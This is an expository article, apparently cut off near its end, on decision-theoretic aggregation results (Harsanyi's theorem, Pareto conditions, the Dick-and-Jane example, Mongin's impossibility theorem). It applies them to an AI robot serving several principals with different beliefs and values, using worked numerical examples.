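# Formal results on one agent serving several principals with different beliefs and values

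## Principals, preferences and Harsanyi's theorem

Economists call someone or something that acts on another party's behalf an agent, and they call that party a principal. Many agents have several principals. A trustee manages one fund for several heirs, a board runs a company for shareholders who disagree about its prospects, and an AI system may take instructions from everyone in a household. Since the 1950s, economists and philosophers, and more recently AI researchers, have proved theorems about agents whose principals have different values, different beliefs, or both. These theorems show what form the agent's objective can take, and when an agent that gives weight to every principal must sacrifice a preference the principals share to keep a single coherent objective.

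*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) uses the example of a household robot that serves Alice and her husband Bob. Suppose the robot has one free afternoon. Alice would like it to plant out her seedlings, and Bob would like it to clean the kitchen. Heavy rain would kill the seedlings, and Alice puts the chance of a dry afternoon at 80 percent while Bob puts it at 30 percent. What should the robot maximize? It could use Alice's wishes with Alice's forecast, Alice's wishes with Bob's forecast, or some mixture of both people's wishes and forecasts.

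LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, counts conflict among principals as a separate way for an AI system to go wrong, alongside a badly specified objective and a lack of information about what the system is doing. A system can perform well and transparently and still serve one group at another's expense. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a matter of governance. The theorems are narrower in scope and show what follows for the agent's objective when the principals and their preferences are taken as given.

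### Utility, probability and policy

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the principal likes more. For choices under risk, the size of the gaps between the numbers matters as well as their order. The usual way of measuring the gaps, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s, uses gambles. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates it with fruit. If someone likes bananas best, coconuts least and strawberries in between, a banana can be given utility 1 and a coconut utility 0. The utility of a strawberry is then the probability s at which this person would be equally happy with the strawberry or with a gamble that gives a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise. A person who would accept the gamble even when the chance of a banana is small has a low s.

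The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities, with each utility multiplied by the probability of the outcome:

U(p) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₘu(xₘ)

A lottery p is a list of outcomes x₁ to xₘ with their probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a principal ranks lotteries by expected utility if its preferences obey four axioms. The principal can compare any two lotteries (completeness), its preferences never form a cycle (transitivity), and small enough changes in probability do not overturn a strict preference (continuity). The fourth axiom, independence, is the one critics attack. It requires that a principal who prefers one lottery to another still does so after the same chance of a third lottery is mixed into both.

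The resulting utility function is unique except for its scale and zero point. Multiplying all its values by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to them all, doesn't change the ranking of lotteries, just as the warmer of two days is warmer in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Much of the dispute about Harsanyi's theorem comes from this freedom to choose the scale and zero point.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated probabilities as part of the description of a lottery. This suits roulette, but a horse race comes with no given probabilities. Economists call the first case "risk" and the second "uncertainty". Leonard Savage's 1954 theory starts from options that assign a consequence to each possible state of the world, without any probabilities, and derives both a utility function and a unique set of probabilities from the principal's preferences among those options. The derived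 probabilities are called subjective, and those the principal holds before the agent has observed anything are its prior. *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) points out that different people use the same probabilities for roulette but typically different ones for a horse race.

The robot's afternoon is a horse race, meaning a gamble whose probabilities are subjective. If planting is worth 10 to Alice in dry weather and 0 in rain, and she gives dry weather a probability of 0.8, its expected utility for her is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Bob knows her utilities but gives dry weather a probability of 0.3, so he would calculate her expected utility as 0.3 × 10 = 3.

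A real robot makes many choices in a row and learns along the way, so its principals have to judge whole policies. A policy is a rule that fixes the agent's action for every history of observations and past actions ("start in the garden, and go in to do the kitchen if the sky darkens"). The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step of a POMDP, the agent acts, the world's state changes with probabilities that depend on the action, and the agent receives an observation that gives only partial information about the new state. Given probabilities for the starting state and a utility for each course of events, every policy has an expected utility. Alice and Bob can describe the same robot, with the same sensors and possible movements, by different POMDPs because they disagree about how the world behaves or what is worth having.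 Each policy then has one expected utility under Alice's POMDP and one under Bob's. Policies are options, so the conditions that follow apply to them too.

### The Pareto conditions

It seems that the robot should at least not act against a preference that Alice and Bob share, however it settles the conflict between garden and kitchen. Pareto conditions, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, make this precise. They relate the principals' rankings to the aggregate ranking ("the aggregate" for short), which is the ranking the agent acts on. Three versions are in use.

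- *Pareto indifference*: if every principal is indifferent between two options, so is the aggregate.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every principal strictly prefers one option to another, so does the aggregate.
- *Strong Pareto*: if every principal finds one option at least as good as another, so does the aggregate, and if at least one of those principals strictly prefers it, the aggregate strictly prefers it as well.

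Strong Pareto implies both of the others. A robot can easily satisfy weak Pareto in an unattractive way, by ranking everything exactly as Alice does, since Alice prefers anything that both owners prefer. That robot violates strong Pareto whenever Alice is indifferent between two options and Bob is not. Pareto indifference is lax in another way, because an aggregate could satisfy it while preferring whatever a principal dislikes. Pitis adopts it for this reason. If everyone except one sociopath is indifferent between two options, he wants to allow the aggregate to prefer the option the sociopath likes less.

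When the options are uncertain, one can apply these conditions to either ex ante or ex post judgments. Each principal makes an ex ante judgment before the uncertainty resolves, using their own probabilities and utilities. An ex post judgment is a comparison of the options' results within each state of the world. Alice may judge planting better than cleaning ex ante but much worse ex post if the seedlings wash away. Every version of the ex ante Pareto condition takes the principals' preferences over uncertain options as given, including the beliefs behind them.

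Respecting unanimity ex ante is also more demanding than respecting it ex post. A sure result is equivalent to an option that gives the same result in every state, so, as Mongin and Pivato note, an expected-utility aggregate that respects unanimity ex ante also respects it ex post. The converse does not hold. When the principals share probabilities, an agent can satisfy both conditions, and Harsanyi's theorem describes the agent that does.

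### Harsanyi's theorem

Welfare economics in the early 1950s had little to offer on uncertainty. Its classic theorems, and Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting, dealt with people who knew exactly what they were choosing between. The economist John Harsanyi broke with this. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, began from three assumptions:

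1. Each principal ranks lotteries by expected utility.
2. The aggregate ranks lotteries by expected utility.
3. The aggregate is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all the principals are.

Everyone uses the same probabilities, since the probabilities belong to the lotteries. Let U₁ to Uₙ be utility functions for the principals and W a utility function for the aggregate. Then there are numbers a₁ to aₙ and a constant c such that, for every lottery p,

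W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + c

The numbers a₁ to aₙ are the weights. Under Pareto indifference alone, they can have any sign. Under strong Pareto, one can choose them all to be positive. Weak Pareto yields nonnegative weights, not all zero, provided there is some pair of lotteries that all the principals strictly rank the same way.

None of Harsanyi's assumptions is about addition, but together they imply that the agent's utility is a weighted sum of its principals' utilities. An agent that satisfies them does not multiply those utilities, give priority to whichever principal is worst off, or give extra credit to compromises. Pitis points out that the weights are also the same in every state and under every policy.

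Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace the addition to a comparison between two coin tosses. Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries, and both put bananas at the top of their scales (1) and coconuts at the bottom (0). In one toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Each is therefore indifferent between the tosses, so by Pareto indifference the two tosses rank equally in the aggregate.

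Let a banana be worth 1 and a coconut 0 to both Ann and Bob, and let the aggregate's utility be 1 when both get bananas and 0 when both get coconuts. Let x be its utility for "apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob". The toss between that outcome and coconuts for both is worth ½x. The other toss is between "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" and "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob". When Bob gets a coconut either way, the aggregate must follow Ann's ranking, so if her utility for an apple is a, the aggregate's utility for the first outcome is aw, where w is its utility for "banana for Ann, coconut for Bob". Similarly, its utility for the second outcome is sv, where s is Bob's utility for a strawberry and v is the aggregate's utility for "coconut for Ann, banana for Bob". This toss is therefore worth ½(aw + sv). The two tosses are equally good, so x = aw + sv, a sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities with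 weights w and v.

The argument depends on indifference between the tosses. Ann's own prospects are the same in both, and so are Bob's, so the aggregate preference must also be indifferent, even though the two fare alike in only one of the tosses. Someone who values equality of results might well prefer that toss, and such a person has a reason to reject ex ante Pareto even when Ann and Bob share the same probabilities.

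The fruit argument needs outcomes that recombine freely, so that any fruit for Ann can go with any fruit for Bob, but a proof by linear algebra does not. Suppose there are m outcomes, and write each utility function as a vector of m numbers, with u₁ to uₙ for the principals and w for the aggregate. A lottery is also a vector of m numbers, and its expected utility is its dot product with the utility vector. Take two lotteries and let d be their difference. The entries of d sum to zero, and any vector whose entries sum to zero can be scaled down to the difference of two lotteries. A principal is indifferent between the lotteries exactly when d is perpendicular to its utility vector. Pareto indifference therefore means that any d perpendicular to u₁, …, uₙ and to the vector (1, …, 1) is also perpendicular to w. A vector that is perpendicular to everything perpendicular to a given set of vectors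 must be a linear combination of that set. So w is a weighted sum of u₁ to uₙ plus a constant, which is the theorem.

*More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) proves the theorem with a separating hyperplane, and the same tool shows that the weights are positive under strong Pareto. With two principals, each possible switch from one lottery to another can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are Alice's gain, Bob's gain and the aggregate's loss. Strong Pareto rules out any switch for which none of the three is negative and at least one is positive. The points and their multiples therefore form a line or a plane through the origin that meets the region of non-negative triples only at the origin. It follows that some plane contains all the points and has a perpendicular vector with three positive entries. Dividing Alice's and Bob's entries by the aggregate's entry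 gives the two weights.

### A worked example

In a variant of the example, the seedlings are in a greenhouse, so the weather no longer matters, and there is a third job, sorting the garage, which both owners would quite like the robot to do.

| Option | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Aggregate, weights 1 and 1 | Aggregate, weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant the seedlings | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
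| Clean the kitchen | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sort the garage | 6 | 6 | 12 | 18 |

With equal weights the robot sorts the garage, and it does so as long as neither weight is more than one and a half times the other. If Alice's weight is double Bob's, it plants instead.

Suppose now that the garage is worth only 5 to each owner. A coin toss between planting and cleaning is also worth 5 to each, so both owners are indifferent between the toss and the garage, and Pareto indifference requires the robot to be indifferent too. With weights a and b, planting is worth 10a and cleaning 10b, so the toss is worth 5a + 5b, and the garage must be worth exactly that. If a designer set the garage's value slightly higher to reward compromise, the robot would prefer the garage to a coin toss that both owners consider just as good. If the garage is worth only 4 to each owner, it is never the robot's best option.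 It beats planting only if b is more than 1.5a, and it beats cleaning only if a is more than 1.5b. No positive weights meet both conditions, because both owners prefer the coin toss to the garage.

The example also shows that Pareto indifference can fail to restrict the aggregate. At 6 to each, no two different lotteries over the three jobs leave both owners indifferent between them, so any utilities for the three jobs would fit the formula for some choice of weights and constant. Strong Pareto still requires the weights to be positive. With two principals, Pareto indifference normally restricts the aggregate only when there are at least four options, and it restricts it more as options are added. A robot with thousands of available policies has far more options than that minimum.

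### What fixes the weights

The theorem shows that weights exist but does not determine their size, partly because each person's utility scale can be chosen freely. If Bob's scale runs from 0 to 100, the kitchen is worth 100 to him and the garage (at its original value) 60, but his preferences are the same as before. With both weights left at 1, the totals become 10 for planting, 100 for cleaning and 66 for the garage, so the robot cleans the kitchen. To keep the old behaviour, the designer has to cut Bob's weight to 0.1. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until the scales are fixed. Greaves accepts this criticism in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* and holds that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Even with fixed scales, the weights need not be unique. If Alice and Bob have identical utilities, any division of the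 same total weight between them gives the same aggregate.

There are several proposals for filling the gap. Relative utilitarianism rescales each principal's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them. This is workable, but it gives a principal with hardly anything at stake the same range as one with everything at stake. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, which says that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This puts everyone's utility on a single scale with equal weights, but the principle makes sense only if one can already compare Alice's well-being with Bob's. Mongin (1994) restates the theorem for many possible sets of utility functions at once, so that the weights no longer vary from one set to the next.

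In Harsanyi's second argument, the impartial observer theorem, a rational observer ranks lotteries given an equal chance of turning out to be any member of the society. With n members, each receives a weight of 1/n. The problem, as Mongin and Pivato explain, is that there can be many impartial observers. If observers form their own probabilities of being each person, instead of using the equal chances Harsanyi stipulated, each observer arrives at a different set of weights.

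Philosophers disagree about whether the aggregation theorem involves comparisons between people. John Broome holds that it presupposes them, and Richard Jeffrey thought one could derive them from it. Harsanyi held that a rational person "must likewise act as if he made quantitative interpersonal comparisons of utility". Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Jacob Nebel, who argues that the theorem neither presupposes comparisons nor implies them. The algebra supports this view, since no step in the proof compares Alice's 10 with Bob's 10. Whoever picks the weights makes the comparison, whether that is the manufacturer, a court or the couple.

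### Two objections

Harsanyi presented the theorem as support for utilitarianism, the doctrine that the good is the sum of everyone's well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount how it first won acclaim in social ethics, and how Amartya Sen then objected that it was hardly relevant to the field. Sen argued that the utilities in Harsanyi's sum need not be amounts of well-being, a point John Weymark later developed. Suppose someone prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. This person's utility function rises more from $0 to $500 than from $500 to $1,000, but that only restates the preference for the safe option. It is no evidence that the first $500 brings more satisfaction than the second. If utility were the square root of well-being, the sum of utilities would favour giving two people five units of well-being each (a total of about 4.5) over giving one person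 ten and the other none (about 3.2), while a utilitarian would be indifferent. Harsanyi's formula would then express prioritarianism, the view that gains to the worse off count for more.

Greaves answers that before decision theory, "well-being" had no settled scale, so people could rank lives but there was no fact about whether one gap between lives was exactly twice another. If she is right, utilities from gambles supply the missing definition, and the dispute is only verbal. Mongin and Pivato are more cautious. They accept the critics' point that these utilities might not measure well-being, but object that it doesn't show that they do not, and they note that further axioms can supply the link. The question matters for an agent that is supposed to promote its principals' welfare, but much less for one that only has to respect their preferences, because the formula holds whatever the utilities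 measure.

In 1967 Peter Diamond objected to the assumption that the aggregate maximizes expected utility. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate the objection with one donated kidney and two patients who need it equally and have waited equally long. Many people would hold a lottery. But if it is equally good for either patient to get the kidney, an expected-utility aggregate values the lottery at the average of two equal numbers, so the lottery is no better than giving the kidney to one patient outright. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that accidents of birth and personal history are already a lottery, and he saw no reason to think a bureaucratic one fairer. Broome replies that the outcomes should be described more fully. He holds that receiving the kidney through a fair procedure is a better outcome than receiving it through favouritism, and once the descriptions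 include this, the preference for the lottery fits expected utility. Bradley and Stefánsson think this is partly right, but that it still has to be shown how to redescribe the outcomes and whether this can be done without contradiction.

One can also side with Diamond and change the theorem's axioms. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, drop independence for the aggregate and assume instead a preference for even-handed randomization. The aggregate then maximizes a quadratic function of the principals' expected utilities. A simple case is the product of two utilities, which is 0 when one patient gets the kidney for certain and ½ × ½ = ¼ when they toss for it. In one of Epstein and Segal's examples, two people toss for an indivisible unit of health, worth 10, and plan to split two units of money, where one unit is worth 2 to either of them and both together are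 worth 3. After the toss, sticking to the plan gives a product of 12 × 2 = 24, but giving all the money to the loser gives 10 × 3 = 30, so an agent that applied the same formula afresh would abandon the plan. Epstein and Segal avoid this by revising the formula after the toss to account for the chances people had before, which means the agent must keep track of past tosses. A forum post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, argues instead that for an AI that is to serve many people, intuitions in favour of equality should be given up where they conflict with Harsanyi's axioms. The post is right that one or the other has to be given up, but the theorem doesn't show that it should be the intuition, and Epstein and Segal's function is at least a consistent alternative.

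### The shared probabilities

Both objections leave in place the assumption that matters most for Alice and Bob, which is that all principals assign the same probabilities to outcomes. Harsanyi's formula has the same p on both sides, and the proof multiplies each principal's utilities by the same vector d, the difference between two lotteries. This is harmless for coin tosses. But on the afternoon with the uncertain weather, Alice gives "plant the seedlings" an 80 percent chance of success and Bob gives it 30 percent. It is therefore a different lottery for each of them, and there is no single p to put into the formula.

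Pitis, who relies on the theorem, acknowledges the caveat and suggests a justification. The agent can use one set of probabilities for everybody, preferably its own if it is better informed, and work with the preferences the principals would have if they shared its beliefs. A robot that puts the chance of dry weather at 50 percent would credit Alice with an expected utility of 5 for planting, although she herself expects 8. Serving her values while overruling her beliefs may serve her well if the robot's forecast is reliable. It is harder to accept when no one can show whose forecast is better, or when the principals will hand over control only on terms that each of them considers good by their own estimate. An agent that takes their preferences as they stand has no common p, and much of Harsanyi's result no longer holds. When two principals differ in both beliefs and values, an expected-utility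 aggregate can respect every preference they share only by ignoring one principal, as a robot that copies Alice does. An agent that gives weight to both and leaves no mutual improvement unused must change those weights as events bear out one prior or the other.

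## Why no single expected-utility maximizer can respect every shared preference

If Alice and Bob have no common forecast, the robot could construct one. Committees often settle on a forecast, then on what each outcome is worth, and choose the option with the highest expected value. Similarly, the robot could average Alice and Bob's probabilities of a dry afternoon (80 and 30 percent) to get 55 percent, add their utilities with equal weights, and maximize the expected total.

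Suppose Alice and Bob, each sure of their own forecast, ask the robot to do only Alice's chores for the next month if the afternoon is dry, and only Bob's if it rains. Compared with the present schedule, the favoured owner gains 10 and the other loses 20. Alice expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and Bob expects to gain 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so both want the change. But the robot's total is −10 whether it is dry or rains, so it refuses, and it would refuse under any other forecast, including Alice's or Bob's.

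Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, proved that the trouble extends to every procedure of this kind. They imposed four conditions:

1. The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs.
2. The group's values depend only on the members' values.
3. If all members hold the same belief, the group holds it too.
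4. The option the group chooses is always Pareto optimal, so no other available option is better for some members and worse for none, by their own estimates.

The only ways of combining beliefs that satisfy all four are dictatorial, meaning that the group's probabilities are always those of one particular member. Even these do not guarantee Pareto optimality. A robot that adopts Alice's forecast but weights the couple's utilities equally still turns down the policy they both want.

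Hylland and Zeckhauser's impossibility result relies on keeping beliefs separate from values, and a group could perhaps do better by letting its forecast depend on what is at stake. The result also concerns procedures that have to work for many possible groups and, as Mongin and Pivato point out, uses a version of a condition from Arrow's theorem about voting. A later example needs none of these assumptions. It concerns two particular people and whether any expected-utility ranking, however someone arrived at it, can respect the preferences they share.

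### Dick and Jane

The example comes from Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish (1989), in *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers*. Dick and Jane are uncertain whether an event E will happen. Both prefer the best prize to a reward r, and r to the worst prize. Let the best prize have utility 1 and the worst 0 for each of them.

| | Probability of E | Utility of r |
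|---|---|---|
| Dick | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Jane | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Each option specifies one lottery if E happens and another if it doesn't. The principals agree on the chances within each lottery and disagree only about the probability of E. Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced this setup in 1963, with a horse race as the uncertain event and a roulette wheel as the source of known chances.

A compromise agent would have its own probability P for E and its own utility U for r. Weak Pareto requires it to share every strict preference that Dick and Jane share. Consider a bet that pays the best prize if E happens and the worst otherwise. The bet is worth 0.1 to Dick and 0.3 to Jane, so both prefer it to any chance of the best prize below 10 percent, and both prefer any chance above 30 percent to the bet. P must therefore lie between 0.1 and 0.3. The same comparisons with r in place of the bet put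 U between 0.1 and 0.4. On a graph of P against U, the compromise lies in a box with Dick at the lower left corner and Jane at the upper right.

So far nothing rules out the middle of the box. The trouble comes from options in which the event and the reward interact, such as these two:

- Option A gives an 80 percent chance of r if E happens, and a 3.5 percent chance of the best prize if it does not.
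- Option B gives a 21.5 percent chance of the best prize if E happens, and a 20 percent chance of r if it does not.

In every other case the options give the worst prize, which is worth 0. To Dick, A is worth 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.035 × 0.9 = 0.0395, and B is worth 0.215 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1, which is also 0.0395. To Jane, both are worth 0.1205. Any small improvement to A therefore makes both of them strictly prefer it, and the compromise agent has to follow. Since the improvement can be as small as one likes, the agent must value A at least as highly as B:

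0.8PU + 0.035(1 − P) ≥ 0.215P + 0.2(1 − P)U

Collecting terms turns this into

(P − 0.2)(U − 0.25) ≥ 0.015

Inside the box, P is at most 0.1 from 0.2, and U is at most 0.15 from 0.25. The product on the left can therefore reach 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 only if both differences are at their maximum size and have the same sign. That happens only at P = 0.1 and U = 0.1, which is Dick, and at P = 0.3 and U = 0.4, which is Jane.

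The average of the two, with P = 0.2 and U = 0.25, makes the left-hand side zero. If the 3.5 percent chance in option A is raised to 4 percent, A is worth 0.044 to Dick and 0.124 to Jane. Both prefer it to B, which they still value at 0.0395 and 0.1205. The averaging agent values A at 0.072 and B at 0.083, so it chooses B even though both people it is supposed to represent prefer A.

Strong Pareto also rules out an agent that copies Dick or Jane, the only two candidates left, so no expected-utility maximizer satisfies it. Dick is indifferent between r and a 10 percent chance of the best prize, while Jane strictly prefers r. Strong Pareto therefore requires the agent to strictly prefer r, but a copy of Dick would be indifferent. Likewise, Jane is indifferent between r and a 40 percent chance of the best prize, while Dick strictly prefers the chance, so a copy of Jane also violates strong Pareto.

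The argument assumes that Dick and Jane rank at least one pair of constant acts the same way. A constant act gives the same result whether or not E happens, and the pair used here is "the best prize for certain" and "the worst prize for certain". Without that agreement, a compromise can exist. For example, suppose two litigants have exactly opposed interests, so the defendant's utility is always minus the plaintiff's. The plaintiff gives E a probability of 0.5 and the defendant gives it 0.4. If their expected utilities are added with weight 2 on the plaintiff and 1 on the defendant, the plaintiff's utility if E happens is multiplied by 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the plaintiff's utility if E does not happen by 2 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4. The sum is the expected utility of an agent with the plaintiff's utilities and a probability of 0.6 for E. This agent satisfies strong Pareto because both weights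 are positive, although its probability for E matches neither litigant's. Both litigants would gladly accept some of the same bets on E, so agreement about some uncertain options is not enough to make a compromise impossible.

### What happens to the weighted sum

An agent can add Dick's and Jane's expected utilities, as Harsanyi's formula does, and the sum respects every preference they share. But the agent that maximizes this sum does not have a single prior and a single utility function, as the separate contributions to the sum show. Each entry below is a probability multiplied by a utility. For example, r in the event E contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to Dick's expected utility.

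| | r, if E | Best prize, if E | r, if not E | Best prize, if not E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dick | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Jane | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Sum | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.60 |

Whether or not E happens, r is worth a tenth of the best prize to Dick (0.01/0.10 if it does, 0.09/0.90 if it does not) and four tenths to Jane. In the sum, r is worth about a third of the best prize if E happens (0.13/0.40) but less than a quarter if it does not (0.37/1.60). Jane thinks E more likely than Dick does, so her utility for r gets more weight if E happens, and no single utility for r fits both columns.

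Other weights don't help. With weight a on Dick and b on Jane, the two ratios are equal only if the "r, if E" entry times the "best prize, if not E" entry equals the product of the other two. The difference between the products is

ab × (0.3 − 0.1) × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.06ab

It vanishes if and only if one of the weights is zero, the two people agree about E, or they agree about r.

If the principals have the same probabilities, these factor out of the sum and leave Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities. If they have the same utilities, the utilities factor out and the agent's probability is a weighted average of the principals' probabilities, a method known as linear pooling. Mongin and Pivato therefore treat Harsanyi's theorem and linear pooling as limiting cases of one analysis.

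### Mongin's theorem

Dick and Jane's options include lotteries whose chances they agree on. Savage's theory, economists' standard account of rational choice, has no such lotteries. *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1995) proves the impossibility within Savage's theory for any number of principals.

*The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, a companion paper by Mongin, explains why the premises are attractive by imagining an insurer who consults a panel of experts about which new policy to sell. The insurer doesn't know how to extract the experts' probabilities and can only ask them to rank the policies. It seems reasonable for the insurer to follow the panel wherever it is unanimous, and for the insurer's own ranking to meet the same standard of rationality as each expert's, especially since the insurer is a person rather than an abstract collective. The theorem shows that the insurer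 generally can't do both without adopting one expert's ranking.

The proof begins by recovering Harsanyi's weighted sum. Savage assumes that events can be divided as finely as one likes, and this makes it possible to find events to which all the principals assign the same probability, whatever else they disagree about. These events can do the work of coin tosses. The rest is algebra. Let principal i have probabilities pᵢ, utilities uᵢ and weight aᵢ, let the agent have probabilities q and utilities w, and set everyone's utility for some reference outcome to zero. Consider an option that gives outcome x in state s and the reference outcome everywhere else. The weighted sum says that

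q(s)w(x) = a₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + … + aₙpₙ(s)uₙ(x)

If the option gives x in every state, the probabilities add up to one and drop out:

w(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x)

Multiplying the second equation by q(s) and subtracting the first leaves

a₁[q(s) − p₁(s)]u₁(x) + … + aₙ[q(s) − pₙ(s)]uₙ(x) = 0

for every state and every outcome. Now suppose that the utility functions are affinely independent, meaning that none of them equals a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. Then the terms cannot cancel one another, and each must be zero separately. Every principal with a nonzero weight must have exactly the agent's probabilities. If no two principals have the same probabilities, only one of them can have a nonzero weight, and the agent's utilities are then that principal's utilities too. (The equations use single states to keep the notation simple. Savage's version works with events.)

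Mongin calls a principal a probability dictator if the agent copies its probabilities, and a utility dictator if the agent copies its utilities. Under weak Pareto, there is a probability dictator if the principals' utilities are affinely independent and a utility dictator if their probabilities are linearly independent. If both independence conditions hold, the same principal is both. Pareto indifference alone also allows an inverse dictator, a principal whose every preference the agent reverses. Strong Pareto requires all the weights to be positive. With affinely independent utilities, every principal would then have to share the agent's probabilities, so there is no solution if any two principals have different probabilities.

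For two principals, the independence conditions are mild. Their probabilities must differ, and neither utility function may be a rescaling of the other or of its opposite. The second condition excludes the litigants. For larger groups, affine independence means that each principal has a pair of lotteries that everyone else considers equally good but they do not. Mongin notes that principals this diverse always agree on something. Suppose one arrangement gives each principal an equal chance of having the lottery they prefer from their own pair carried out, and a second does the same with the lotteries they like less. Everyone prefers the first arrangement, because each principal is indifferent between the two lotteries in anyone else's pair.

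Without the independence conditions, compromises can exist among three or more principals. Suppose Alice and Bob have a daughter, Carol, whose utility for every outcome is the sum of her parents' utilities. Alice still gives dry weather a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.3, but Carol gives it only 0.1. Suppose the robot maximizes a weighted sum of the three expected utilities, with weight 1 for Alice, 6 for Bob and 6 for Carol. Alice's utility enters through her own term and through Carol's, so its total weight is 7, and its weight in dry weather is 1 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.1 = 1.4. Bob's utility has a total weight of 12 and a dry-weather weight of 6 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.1 = 2.4. Each dry-weather weight is a fifth of the corresponding total, so the robot acts as an ordinary expected-utility maximizer with a probability of 0.2 for dry weather and utilities of seven parts Alice to twelve parts Bob. It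 satisfies strong Pareto without adopting any one principal's probabilities or utilities.

This works because Carol's forecast lies outside the range of her parents' forecasts. The probability attached to Alice's utility is a weighted average of her forecast and Carol's, and the one attached to Bob's utility is a weighted average of his forecast and Carol's. These two averages can be equal at a value between 0.1 and 0.3. If Carol gave dry weather 0.5, the average with Alice would be above 0.5 and the average with Bob below it, so they could not be equal.

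It also depends on Carol's utilities matching the formula exactly. If the household adds dog walking to its planting, cleaning and sorting, and this fourth job is worth 0 to each parent and 5 to Carol, the three utility functions become affinely independent. Since all three forecasts differ, weak Pareto then allows only agents that are copies of Alice, Bob or Carol. With thousands of possible outcomes, principals are very unlikely to have utilities that satisfy an exact relation of this kind unless they have adopted one another's interests, as Carol did.

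### How the result differs from Arrow's theorem

Arrow's impossibility theorem also yields a dictator, and Mongin describes his results as similar in style. But the two theorems arise from different difficulties, and the usual ways to avoid Arrow's conclusion do not work here.

Arrow considered rules that turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a group ranking. With at least three options, no such rule can respect unanimous preferences, avoid having a dictator and rank each pair of options only by how individuals rank that pair. A single set of voters may pose no difficulty. Suppose three voters rank options X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. They agree unanimously on no pair, so the group can adopt the order XZY, which overrides no shared preference and copies no voter. Arrow's problem arises from handling this group and all the others by one consistent rule,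 whereas the problem with Dick and Jane arises within a single group. Even if the agent never had to treat another pair of people consistently with them, the only expected-utility rankings that pass weak Pareto would still be Dick's and Jane's own.

Many economists respond to Arrow's theorem by allowing comparisons of utility between people. If we can say that Alice gains twice as much as Bob loses, the group can rank options by total utility. This ranking respects unanimity, makes nobody a dictator and ignores irrelevant options. Such comparisons would settle how much weight Dick's utilities should have relative to Jane's, but the impossibility for Dick and Jane remains unless one of them gets zero weight, because 0.06ab is zero only then.

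The problem remains even when the principals are nearly alike. Suppose Dick's probability for E is 0.200 and Jane's is 0.201, with their utilities for r still at 0.1 and 0.4. If they agreed exactly on E, the agent could give r any utility between 0.1 and 0.4. With a difference of 0.001, weak Pareto again leaves only the two corners. For any two people who rank the best and worst prizes alike but differ over both E and r, the same construction gives a pair of options on which the midpoint between the two people violates their shared preference.

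How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the error. The midpoint's error on such a pair is half the difference in probability times half the difference in utility. For the original Dick and Jane it is 0.015, on a scale where the best prize is worth 1. With probabilities of 0.200 and 0.201 it is 0.000075. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows more generally that if the principals' tastes are close enough, an agent can average their priors, adopt one principal's utilities and stay within a small error of the sum of their expected utilities. The exact theorem still applies to people who nearly agree, but a designer who can tolerate occasional small violations may not need to worry about it.

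### Which premises can go

Someone who wants an agent that gives weight to both Dick and Jane must give up another premise. Expected utility is an obvious candidate, but according to Mongin and Pivato, weakening it doesn't solve the problem. Many alternatives to expected utility weaken Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that a preference between two options should not depend on states in which they give the same result. The impossibility returns under a milder principle, statewise dominance, which says that an option with a better result in every state is the better option.

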